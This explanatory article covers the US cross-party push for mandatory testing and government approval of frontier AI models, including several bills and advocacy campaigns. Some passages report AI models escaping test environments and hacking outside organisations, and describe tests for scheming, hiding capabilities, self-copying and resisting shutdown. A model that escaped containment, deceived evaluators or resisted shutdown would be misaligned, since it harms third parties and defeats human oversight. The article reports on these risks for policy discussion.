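# The left-right alliance for mandatory testing and government approval of frontier AI models

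## What testing, licensing and approval of AI models mean

In 2025 and 2026, American conservatives and progressives began calling for the federal government to test the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models before companies release them. Some also wanted to bar companies from releasing such models without official permission. Neither rule is federal law. Under a testing requirement, the company still decides whether to release a model, whereas under an approval rule the government decides. Journalists, officials and campaigners often blur this distinction by using "testing", "licensing" and "approval" interchangeably.

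### Frontier models and how companies release them

The rules would apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on an enormous set of numbers, called parameters or weights. The developer sets them through training, in which computers process large amounts of text and other data and adjust the weights until the model predicts well. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, explained in his *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023) that a language model takes a person's request and predicts a likely response. He also conceded that OpenAI could not anticipate every use, abuse or failure of its systems, largely because they try to follow whatever instructions people give them.

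A law that applies only to frontier models has to define them, usually by compute, the amount of calculation used in training. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023) set the threshold at more than 10^26 operations. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill by the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, uses the same threshold. The Biden order also covered computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. At full capacity, such a cluster would take a million seconds, or between eleven and twelve days, to perform 10^26 operations.

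Compute is easy to count, but it is a rough guide to danger. The Biden order used a threshold a thousand times lower for models that learn mainly from biological sequence data. Altman told a Senate hearing that a compute threshold would be the easiest option, but he preferred to define the class by what a model can do, such as help create novel biological agents or manipulate what people believe (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* raised the problem that better algorithms can make a model much more capable with no matching rise in compute, so a risky model might fall below the threshold. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution.

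Companies usually release a model in stages. After training, their own staff use it, which is called internal deployment and may continue long after public release. The company then gives access to selected outsiders, such as specialist testers and business partners. Next, it opens the model to the public through an app or an API, which lets other firms' software send requests to the model, and later updates it. Altman described more than six months of evaluation and improvement between the development and public release of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in early 2023. OpenAI cut back some material in the training data, used human ratings of the model's answers to steer it away from harmful ones, and had outside experts look for problems. It also kept control of the weights so it could watch for misuse and act on it. A developer that publishes its weights loses this control, because anyone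 can then run or alter the model and nobody can recall it.

A single test before release can miss capabilities added later. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who testified beside Altman, pointed to what happened after OpenAI added plugins to ChatGPT. Within weeks, he said, outsiders had built AutoGPT, a free program that gave the system access to the internet and source code. A test of GPT-4 on its own would have covered neither the plugins nor AutoGPT.

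The Hawley-Blumenthal bill's ban on deployment does not cover a model that only the developer's employees use, because the bill defines "deploy" as giving access outside the developer's custody, including by open release. The duty to take part in the testing programme starts earlier, when a developer takes steps to begin a training run. In a letter to the White House in May 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked reviewers to also consider "high impact internal deployment".

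### What a test before release looks for

Some tests measure how much a model could help someone with bad intentions. Biden's 2023 order listed the abilities that worried officials: making it easier for non-state actors to develop or use biological weapons, and finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Testers look for such abilities through red-teaming, in which experts play the attacker. They also try to break the model's safeguards, because a model that refuses a plain request may comply after a jailbreak, which is wording or a trick that gets round its training. The Hawley-Blumenthal programme would have to use methods at least as strong as the jailbreaks officials expect in the real world.

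Altman told the Senate that GPT-4 refused more than 99 per cent of requests for content that OpenAI's rules forbade. That figure covers only the requests OpenAI tried, and an attacker can keep rewording a request until the model complies.

Other tests examine how a model behaves when nobody intends harm, including whether it can copy itself to other computers, gather money or computing power, or resist being switched off. Before GPT-4's release, a research group called the Alignment Research Center made a preliminary check of whether the model could carry out certain actions on its own. The 2025 bill names two dangers of this kind, "scheming behavior" and a "loss-of-control scenario". Scheming behavior means deceiving designers or operators, for instance by hiding true capabilities, and a model that did so might hide them from a tester too. A loss-of-control scenario ranges from subverting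 shutdown mechanisms to any deviation from the rules that designers or operators set. Read literally, that would include a chatbot that swears after its maker told it not to, so the Energy Department would have to decide which deviations matter.

The bill also counts "a significant erosion" of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets as an adverse incident. Testers would probably struggle to measure a model's effect on jobs before anybody has used it at work. Daniel Ho of Stanford, quoted in Biometric Update, called testing before release important but insufficient, and wanted a system for reporting harms afterwards.

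### A ladder of government roles

Once somebody has tested a model, the government may do very little with the result or a great deal. The main options, roughly from the lightest to the heaviest, are these:

- Disclosure: the developer must tell officials or the public what it is building and what its own tests found.
- Independent audit: an outside body that is not the government assesses the developer or the model.
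- Mandatory testing: the developer must submit the model to tests, but release does not depend on the result.
- Emergency stop power: officials may halt a model that they can show poses a grave and imminent danger, though nobody needs permission beforehand.
- Approval, also called licensing or preclearance: the developer may not release the model until a government body permits it.
- Outright ban: nobody may build or release a given class of system, whatever the tests find.

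Actual bills combine these measures. According to EY, a House discussion draft of June 2026, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, pairs transparency and incident reports with compulsory third-party audits. DLA Piper's *US Federal* noted that the draft could also preempt, or override, three state laws on frontier developers. The Frontier Act, which a bipartisan group of House members introduced in July, combines audits with a power to halt development. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* reported that the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk". The word "licence" can mislead here, because the bill provides licences for the organisations that assess AI companies, not for models. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar go further and have announced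 a bill to ban "superintelligence", which they define partly as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance.

"Licensing" is also ambiguous. A government can license a company on condition that it follows certain practices, then let the company decide on individual releases, much like a driving licence. It can also require a new decision on every model, which is closer to how regulators approve new drugs.

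### Mandatory testing is not approval

The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is the clearest example of why the terms should be kept apart. It would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and require developers above the compute threshold to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and weights. Anyone who deployed a covered model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The department would test the model and give the developer a formal report on its risks, but the bill sets no pass mark and gives the department no power to block a release. A company whose model did badly could still release it lawfully if it had taken part and supplied what the department asked for.

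Press accounts made the bill sound stronger than it was. Nextgov/FCW's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) presented it as an approval scheme and described fines for operating "without government clearance". Biometric Update wrote of "pre-market approvals". Coverage has also understated calls for approval. When the conservative group Humans First wrote to President Trump in May 2026, it asked for both testing and approval, but The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* opened by describing a call for "mandatory safety testing". The distinction also affects support within the administration. Axios's *Scoop* (2026) reported that even officials who favoured testing had backed away from government approval of models.

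The reporters had some excuse, because the bill does not define what counts as taking part and sets no deadline for the department to finish with a given model. An official might delay a release by insisting that participation was incomplete, which would have much the same effect as a refusal. The bill also tells the Energy Secretary to recommend a permanent system to Congress within 360 days, and the recommendation must cover "licensing requirements", among other subjects. In its *Review* (2025) of the bill, the blog Chemical Facility Security News concluded that the text gives the department no regulatory oversight of developers, but called the arrangement a de facto regulatory scheme and predicted that it would grow into an active one. That prediction may prove right, but it concerns what a later Congress or Energy Secretary would do, and the bill as introduced requires only testing.

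### From the proposals of 2023 to the demands of 2026

Licensing first drew wide attention in Washington on 16 May 2023, at the Senate hearing where Altman testified. Blumenthal chaired it, with Hawley as the senior Republican. Asked for specific rules, Altman proposed an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", tests that a model must pass before deployment, and independent audits. In his written testimony, he used the softer phrase "licensing or registration requirements". He told the senators that he had future systems in mind more than that year's models. Senator Lindsey Graham compared the idea to licences for nuclear plants, and Marcus compared it to the Food and Drug Administration's safety reviews. Christina Montgomery of IBM instead wanted rules for particular uses of AI and saw no need for a new agency.

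That September, Blumenthal and Hawley published a legislative framework. According to the text from Senator Blumenthal's office, an independent body would license companies that build sophisticated general-purpose models if they maintained programmes for risk management, testing before release and incident reporting. The framework did not set a test that each model had to pass.

Biden's order followed on 30 October 2023 and asked for less. It used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute, to direct the Commerce Department to make developers report their training plans, security measures and red-team test results. Developers did not need permission to release a model. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). That September, Hawley and Blumenthal proposed compulsory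 tests, a weaker requirement than the licences they had proposed earlier.

Demands for government approval of AI models returned in 2026. CIO Dive traced the White House's change of mood to the debut of Mythos, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Humans First sent its letter in May. Trump's order of 2 June offered a voluntary review of up to 30 days. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Congressional Research Service, explained that this stopped short of licensing or preclearance. That summer, news emerged that OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out tasks without constant supervision, had hacked the technology company Hugging Face, and more bills followed.

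Some of the people behind these demands want controls on AI but expect the country to keep building it, so the label "anti-AI", which reporters sometimes give them, is loose. Axios used it for Amy Kremer and Brendan Steinhauser, two signers of the Humans First letter. According to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of 'potentially dangerous' AI systems*, that letter's signatories held that America should lead the world in AI innovation and objected to companies releasing untested systems on the public. In July, Steinhauser and Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, signed a letter from Carson's group (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). It asked for evaluation before deployment and oversight of risky releases, and referred to preserving "America's AI leadership".

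Others in the alliance are more hostile to AI. Former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, who also signed the Humans First letter, has called it "the most dangerous technology in the history of mankind", The Standard reported in *As Trump cheerleads for AI some in MAGA world fret*. Sanders and Casar want a permanent ban on superintelligence and a temporary pause in advanced AI development, and no testing regime would provide either.

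## The conservative case for government approval

In mid-May 2026, Steve Bannon and 60 others signed a letter asking President Trump for an executive order that would require testing and government approval of frontier models. Humans First, which describes itself as a conservative social movement, organised the letter.

### The letter and its signatories

The signatories came from several parts of the right. Amy Kremer, who chairs Humans First, rose through the Tea Party, the protest movement against federal spending and regulation that began in 2009. She later helped organise the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Brendan Steinhauser, another Tea Party organiser, runs the Alliance for Secure AI, a non-profit that wants a more cautious approach to AI. The Decoder also listed Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, Ryan Girdusky of the 1776 Project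 PAC and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, which has pressed for AI regulation for years. Around three dozen signatories, more than half the list, were church leaders, according to WCBM.

They argued that frontier models can already, or soon will, help people design bioweapons, break into critical infrastructure or manipulate financial markets. The companies building these models are racing one another with little accountability, they wrote, and "we cannot trust these companies to police themselves", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* (2026). Some firms, they added, had openly discussed selling their best systems to countries with different values. Gizmodo's *Steve Bannon Petitions Trump to Review New AI Models Before Their Release* quotes their conclusion that "no private corporation should have unilateral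 authority" to deploy technology that could shake the country's security and stability.

This distrust of the companies is a reason to require government approval as well as testing. If a developer cannot be trusted to judge its own model, it makes little sense to test the model and then let the developer ignore the result. Bannon asked for both in Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release*: "we must have mandatory testing and government approval".

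The signatories compared AI with two industries that already need government permission before they act. "Nuclear materials are strictly controlled," they wrote. "Aviation systems undergo rigorous certification." An airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the regulator has approved the design. The comparison is a good argument for making developers prove their products safe. It is less useful for deciding what would count as proof, because aviation regulators base their standards on decades of crashes and engineering tests, and AI testers have no such record. The accounts in Axios, the Washington Examiner and Gizmodo mention no agency, pass mark or deadline in the signatories' request.

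### National security

National security is the conservative argument that leads most directly to government approval. If someone used a model to engineer a disease or attack the power grid, the harm would reach people who had never used the model, and no lawsuit could undo it. Even conservatives who want a small government usually count defence among its proper jobs.

The Future of Life Institute (2026) made a similar demand on 3 June, the day after Trump ordered a voluntary review. It wanted a mandatory review of the most powerful systems, with the government able to block any that posed an unacceptable risk to national security. It cited Anthropic's Mythos, which it said could find software flaws that experts had missed for decades. Officials could refuse a model only on security grounds, which is a narrower power than "government approval" might suggest.

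In NPR's *Why Steve Bannon sided with Sanders, not Trump, on AI* (2026), Bannon called for immediate executive action while Congress works on legislation, followed by a more detailed regulatory system. He suggested something like the Atomic Energy Commission, which controlled nuclear materials and licensed civilian reactors until the 1970s. He would cut China off from American technology to gain time to build this system, and would also expel Chinese nationals who work for American AI companies. Expelling them would be a serious loss to American research. NPR cited a Carnegie Endowment study which found that, of 100 top Chinese AI researchers at American companies or universities in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions years later.

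Humans First moved in the same direction in October, when it published an "America First AI Policy" platform that included export controls and visa restrictions (Gold 2026, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*). Such measures might keep American technology from a rival, but they would not stop an American company from releasing a dangerous model at home. A conservative who worries mainly about China could support them and see no need for government approval.

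### Distrust of technology executives

Kremer is the leading voice of the populist objection. In an April op-ed for The Washington Times (2026), she wrote that the billionaires now shaping AI policy had silenced Trump after the 2020 election and removed conservatives from their platforms for questioning the official account of COVID-19. She accused them of trying to co-opt the MAGA movement, as she said establishment politicians and monied interests had tried to co-opt the Tea Party. The May letter makes a similar complaint about "unelected elites" who experiment on the public.

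If these executives cannot be trusted, they should not regulate themselves. But government approval is not the only way to limit their power. Independent audits, liability for damage or breaking up large companies would do so too, and Kremer's op-ed asked only for "commonsense regulations and safeguards". NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI* reported that Humans First's main campaign, when the group began, urged politicians to refuse money from AI companies.

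The populist argument also creates a problem for approval. In Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, Kremer said that the industry had "built a moat around the White House" and had bought off everybody it could, down to county commissioners. If she is right, the officials who approve models might be bought off too. Bannon, who still wants a regulator, sees part of this danger. He told NPR that new rules could give the largest laboratories a "moat" against competitors and let them shift financial risk to the public.

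### Jobs and children

Axios reported that, for more than a year before the letter, Bannon had been warning his audience that AI could devastate employment. Kremer wrote in her op-ed that machines were taking over work that had given people dignity and a wage. In Axios' *MAGA's AI juggling act* (2025), MAGA leaders in Washington said they were looking for ways to protect working-class Americans while promoting AI.

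Worry about job losses is a weak argument for approval as the letter describes it. A model that cannot help anyone build a weapon may still do an accountant's job, and the more reliable it is, the more jobs it can do. Officials could refuse it only if the law let them consider employment, which would give them a veto over labour-saving technology. Few conservatives have wanted the government to have that power. Wage support, retraining or limits on how employers use AI would address the problem more directly.

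Concern for children also mostly supports remedies other than government approval. Texas state senator Angela Paxton, a Republican and former school counsellor, fought a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws because it would have undone protections that Texas had just passed. "We don't beta-test on our kids", she told Woolf in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. But she also wanted Texas to keep its regulation light. Woolf described the case of Adam Raine, who took his own life at 16. His father told senators that a chatbot had encouraged him, and his parents are suing OpenAI.

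Kremer said in the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) that stories about children manipulated by chatbots had drawn her to the cause, and she described her agenda as "family-first". In Florida, though, she pressed for a different kind of law, leading a group to the state House speaker's office to demand a vote on Governor Ron DeSantis's AI bill, according to Spitfire News. The bill would require a parent's permission before a child could open an account with a companion chatbot. An approval body could check how a frontier model responds to a suicidal teenager, but it would not cover a companion app built on an older or smaller model. Most of the protection would therefore have to come from laws like the one proposed in Florida.

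### The religious objection

Some conservatives object mainly to the attempt to build something greater than man. Joe Allen, who covered AI for Bannon's *War Room* podcast and helped start Humans First, told Woolf that he considered it "among the most blasphemous endeavors that one could embark upon". He believes developers intend to copy the human mind and then surpass it with a de facto god. Steinhauser described a similar belief among evangelicals that God made humans in his image and gave them a special place on Earth, and that nothing should supersede them. His wife Randan, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI's work with churches, argued in Shapira's interview *Can Republicans STOP AI Doom?* that people who honour God may have "a moral obligation to stand up and fight for humanity".

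Bannon combines this objection with his dislike of the industry's leaders. On a 2025 podcast that Salon quoted, he accused them of wanting money and power, and of seeking eternal life because they reject the beliefs of the "Judeo-Christian West".

Taken strictly, the religious argument leads to a ban. If building a rival to man is blasphemy, a government permit does not make it right, however well the machine behaves in tests. The objection also does not depend on the dangers that testers look for. Allen told Transformer that he was never convinced AI would bring collective ruin, though he found the warnings compelling enough to build a movement on.

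Other believers want much less than a ban. Perrigo's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate* reports that the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez wrote to Trump in May 2025 to support AI tools that cure diseases and oppose "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". They asked him for an advisory council, according to The Christian Post's *Evangelicals urge 'AI President' Trump to launch advisory council*. Rasley, in *Don’t Put These Woke Globalists In Charge Of American Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that he would worry less about a model whose highest values came from the Ten Commandments, the Bible and the country's founding documents. His remedy is an AI with different values, and he might not want federal officials to choose them.

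The pastors who signed the Humans First letter may see approval as a practical compromise, because an official with the power to refuse a model could block the kind of machine they fear and still allow ordinary tools.

### Why opponents of regulators make an exception

The Tea Party taught its members to distrust federal agencies. Kremer's op-ed comes closest to explaining why conservatives would still demand that AI companies get federal permission. She regards the companies as the greater threat to liberty because they have already censored conservatives and now make decisions for everyone without being elected. On this view, a company that releases an untested system to the public is exercising a kind of political power, and voters can at least remove the politicians who oversee a regulator.

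The letter's demand may have been easier to accept because its signatories asked for an order from a president they trust, whose "strong, principled, and pragmatic leadership" they praised. They did not have to defend a new bureaucracy in general, although any such order would give the next president the same power. Trump was unpersuaded. In September he said that the only guardrail AI needed was a smart president, meaning himself. Bannon told NPR that he and Trump were "going to have to disagree" on the issue.

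Conservatives who oppose regulation often argue that it would let China take the lead in AI. Kremer replied in The Washington Times that the people who make this argument also want to sell China the chips it needs to win. The charge of inconsistency is fair against some of them, but it does not show that requiring approval would leave American developers unharmed.

Campaigners also say that Republican voters support them. A 2025 Pew survey, reported by Salon, found that 56 per cent of Republicans worried that AI regulation would not go far enough, compared with 64 per cent of Democrats. After the November 2026 elections, Wiblin said in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that almost 80 per cent of Republicans would keep AI safety rules even if they slowed development. These questions were about regulation in general, and a voter who wants rules may still dislike requiring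 a federal official to approve each model.

Some conservatives distrust the laboratories but oppose government approval. The Townhall opinion article *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) argued that Americans were right to be sceptical of the laboratories, but it preferred the voluntary accord that Trump reached with them in September to years of rulemaking by slow agencies. It also proposed that each developer pledge to use at least 75 per cent of its computing power to serve users. The outside evaluators already promised under the accord would check compliance, without a new agency.

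### Who founded and funds Humans First

The right's sharpest attacks on Humans First concern its origins. Allen told Transformer that he began discussing the group in the summer of 2025 with Oliver Zhang and Dan Hendrycks, who run the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that researches AI risks and has a lobbying arm. In January 2026, Zhang and a colleague incorporated what became Humans First. Jeremy Ornstein, an organiser of the group, told NBC News that the Center had incubated it and given it an initial loan.

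Humans First opened to the public in March as a nonpartisan movement. Kremer led its conservative side, and the progressive organiser Alexander McCoy led its left. In April it became an openly conservative group under Kremer, who said the two sides spoke and worked too differently to share an organisation. Allen, who had wanted a movement outside the parties, left the group.

Kremer told Transformer in the summer that Humans First had not repaid the loan, but she would not say how much it was. The group did not answer a question about other funders. The Center for AI Safety had itself received more than $10.5 million between November 2022 and early 2024 from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz finances that foundation, which grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Transformer disclosed that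 Coefficient Giving is also its own main funder.

Conservative writer Jordan Schachtel used these links in The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* to argue that AI safety campaigners had built a fake grassroots movement to infiltrate the right. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, shared Schachtel's criticism and called the group "a censorship power play". In July, Berrien's *Fake MAGA?* accused the group of posing as conservative while using a leftist network to arrange protests.

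Kremer replied in the Washington Examiner that Humans First had taken no money from Moskovitz and had separated from the Center before she joined. But Steinhauser told Transformer that people at the Center had asked him who could lead the conservative half and that he had recommended her, which is hard to reconcile with her claim about the separation. Allen denied that anyone had recruited him as a front, telling NBC News, "I have not been head-hunted and stooged."

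The critics are right about where the group came from, but that does not make its leaders' views insincere. Allen and Bannon were attacking AI well before Humans First existed. The safety organisations may have had more influence on the choice of remedy than on those views. Kremer asked for unspecified safeguards in April, and a month later she signed a letter demanding government approval alongside a man from the Future of Life Institute, which soon made a similar demand, though this does not prove who drafted the letter.

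The protesters whom Transformer met in New Jersey in July did not seem to be paid either. They included Democrats and Republicans, few knew much about Humans First beyond its name, and a local organiser learned only that day about Kremer's part in the January 6 rally. They had come to stop a data centre in their town, which people can oppose without having a view on whether the federal government should approve AI models.

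## The progressive case for public control of frontier AI

Progressives distrust AI companies as much as Kremer and Bannon do, but they worry more about ownership and profit than about the politics of particular executives. They argue that a few firms are making decisions that affect everyone, and that they earn money by releasing models whether or not anyone has shown the models to be safe.

### Why the seller should prove safety

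Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent who sits with the Democrats, said in his office's announcement *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that humanity's future could not be left to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs". In the same announcement, Representative Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, complained that advanced AI was "less regulated than the average food truck".

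Progressives want AI developers to bear the burden of proof before they release a model. A food truck already needs a permit before it serves anyone. If customers could only sue, they would have to fall ill first and then prove the cause. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under Biden, said that the country had long made banks, drug makers and nuclear operators meet public terms before doing business. Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter* quoted her as saying that AI companies "should be no different".

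Much of the evidence for this view comes from the AI companies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said there is a one-in-four chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly," according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). That figure is a guess, and an executive may have reasons to make his product sound powerful. But the progressive argument does not depend on the figure being right, because a seller who thinks disaster is that likely has hardly shown that the product is safe.

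Competition makes the problem worse. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, Senator Bernie Sanders's office cited Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said he would support a pause if other companies and countries paused too. If each developer would slow down only when its rivals do, someone outside the industry has to make them all slow down together. Sanders's office also listed promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to stop or delay work that advanced faster than their safeguards, and accused all three of doing nothing meaningful to keep those promises.

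An OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer publicly backed Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Consumer campaigner Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project has supported a plan to require AI companies to obtain federal charters.

Labour leaders have also joined the cause, though not always in support of a particular bill. Scripps News reported that Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, spoke at a September event in Washington where Sanders and Bannon also appeared. The organisers' declaration called for keeping humans in control of AI development and holding companies accountable for the harm they cause. Weingarten's appearance did not commit her to supporting government approval of each model.

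Sanders's concern about labour is largely who gains when machines replace workers. In June, he introduced a bill for a public investment fund, financed by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. Such a fund could share out the profits of automation.

### The Sanders-Casar ban

Sanders announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. He and Casar formally introduced the bill on 23 September, though some reports treated the announcement as its introduction. After the November elections, Landes noted in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the bill is S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. It was then still in committee in both chambers.

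The sponsors narrowed their definition of superintelligence between those two dates. Sanders and Casar's first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. A chatbot that only matched people at many kinds of office work might have qualified. By the time the sponsors introduced the bill, a system had to exceed human performance across most domains, according to their statement in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

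Even the narrower wording leaves a lot unsettled, including whether "human" means an average adult or the best expert in each field. Few adults can translate Finnish or prove a theorem, so a court that chose the average adult might find that some current models are already close to the threshold.

A system can also count as superintelligence if it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, which includes overthrowing the federal government. Nobody can test for that directly, so officials would have to infer it from smaller feats, such as breaking into a protected network or evading shutdown in a simulation.

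The bill would forbid anyone to develop, deploy, acquire or distribute superintelligence, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. A new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence would enforce the ban and supervise the destruction of any such system. It would also oversee the removal of certain dangerous abilities from other models, including the ability to subvert a shutdown command. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explained as forced dissolution.

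The temporary pause would affect more companies in the short run. Stan (2026) reported in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the pause would cover systems trained using 10^25 or more operations, one-tenth of the threshold in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. A computing cluster of the size named in Biden's order could perform that many operations in about 28 hours.

The pause would start at once and end when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Because the pause would have no fixed end date, a president who tried to cripple the department by leaving posts empty would also prolong the pause. Ordinary delays in hiring or rulemaking could also hold up the whole industry.

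Sanders accepts that a ban in one country would not be enough. The bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence and to use export controls to prevent it. He compared the task to Ronald Reagan's nuclear negotiations with Mikhail Gorbachev.

### A ban and an approval regime are different demands

The Sanders-Casar department would have to oversee the destruction of any system that outperformed people at nearly everything, even if it behaved perfectly in every test. An approval body would have good reason to license the same system.

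A person can sincerely support government testing and approval but oppose a ban on superintelligence, or the reverse. Someone who thinks nobody could ever control superintelligence may believe a federal licence for it would make a reckless act look legitimate. A developer may welcome a test it expects to pass but will resist a law that forbids its main ambition.

The Sanders-Casar bill would ban superintelligence permanently. After the pause, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell other advanced AI, and federal approval before deploying it. The department would therefore still need good tests to tell whether a model counted as superintelligence. It would also have to judge some systems before they existed, because the ban covers development.

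This control over development is where the progressive proposal differs most from a check before release, and recent events support it. OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and then attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had reached the internet from test environments run by outside evaluators and entered the systems of three organisations. MeriTalk described a similar case at Meta, where a mistake in a test's setup gave a model internet access and it hacked another company. A rule that applied only at public release would have stopped none of these incidents. A licence to build could at least have set conditions for how developers isolate models during testing.

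### A federal charter modelled on banking

Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington State, wants every AI company to hold a federal charter, as national banks already must. A charter is the government's permission to operate in a line of business, which it can revoke if the company breaks the charter's terms. Jayapal set out her plan on 1 October in her office's *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026). She calls it the National AI Charter Act and refers to it as a bill, but at the end of November it was still a framework and had not been introduced in Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026).

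Congress would have to approve the charters of companies worth $1 billion or more. A new National AI Charter Authority, funded by charter fees, would decide on charters for smaller companies. Every company would have to seek approval again after ten years. Its executives would certify safety and compliance each quarter under penalty of perjury, and federal inspectors could order an emergency shutdown.

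A bank charter covers the institution, and the regulator does not approve each loan. Under Jayapal's framework, a chartered AI company would have to demonstrate each high-risk system's safety in an isolated government facility and get federal approval before releasing it. The licensing plan that Blumenthal and Hawley published in 2023 would have required a licence for the company but not approval of each product.

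The charter would also require the companies' boards to include a union representative, a public-interest advocate and a technical safety specialist. The companies would have to recognise unions and bargain with workers, and they could not compel employees to train systems designed to replace them. These rules would benefit workers more directly than a safety test, because a union can bargain over how an employer introduces a model that has passed every test.

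Jayapal would also bar companies from owning both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on, arguing that chip and cloud companies could otherwise control the models that depend on them. She would keep AI companies out of search and social media as well. A tax on some uses of personal data, along with civil penalties, would fund cash payments to Americans. States could still pass stricter laws.

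The framework does not define "AI company", so it is unclear whether a hospital that adapts an existing model for its own patients would need a charter. Having Congress approve the largest firms one by one is also a strange choice for a plan meant to reduce corporate power. It would give elected representatives the final say, but also give the richest companies a reason to lobby every member who votes on their charter. A bank regulator, by contrast, must apply standing criteria to every applicant.

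### Cantwell's audits before release

Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published a narrower, six-part framework on 7 October, which MeriTalk described in *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, would set safety standards for systems capable of causing catastrophic harm. Government and independent experts would test models continuously. Independent auditors would check that a covered model met the federal safeguards before its developer released it.

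At a Senate hearing in July, Cantwell had put more emphasis on government testers, saying that federal agencies and the National Laboratories must take the lead and rejecting self-certification by companies. EIN Presswire's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing* quoted her witness Asad Ramzanali of Vanderbilt University, who pointed out that the government already employs biologists and nuclear weapons experts. A private auditor might struggle to match their expertise, especially where a test depends on classified knowledge.

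How close her plan comes to government approval depends on what happens when a model fails its audit. If the developer is barred from releasing the model, the auditor in effect decides whether it can be released, even though no official signs a permit. If the developer only has to disclose the failure, the plan is closer to mandatory testing. IANS's *US senator proposes AI crisis hotline with China* described the proposed standards as enforceable. The libertarian Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* noted that NIST's standards are usually voluntary and counted that in the plan's favour. A progressive who wants a binding rule would want the eventual bill to make the standards mandatory.

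Cantwell may soon be able to write that bill, since the November elections put her in line to chair the committee. But Democrats have not settled on her approach. National Law Review reported that they still disagreed about licensing, charters and liability. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act, for example, would let people sue developers for some harms, but Jayapal thinks remedies of this kind come too late.

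### Present harms and future catastrophes

Some people on the left fear that talk of catastrophe distracts from harms that AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance and lost jobs. *Zero Trust AI Governance*, a framework from Accountable Tech, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, accused industry leaders of warning about extinction in public while lobbying against meaningful accountability in private. It also objected that the rules these leaders preferred were slow and hard to enforce, and left the burden on people already harmed.

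An approval regime for frontier models could have the same faults. Officials might spend years perfecting a test for bioweapons while employers kept using screening software that marks down women. A compute threshold would miss that software, because sorting job applications takes far fewer than 10^25 operations. The regime would not address many voters' complaints either. Landes reported that about 33 restrictive measures on data centres passed in local votes in November, mainly because of utility bills, noise and strain on infrastructure.

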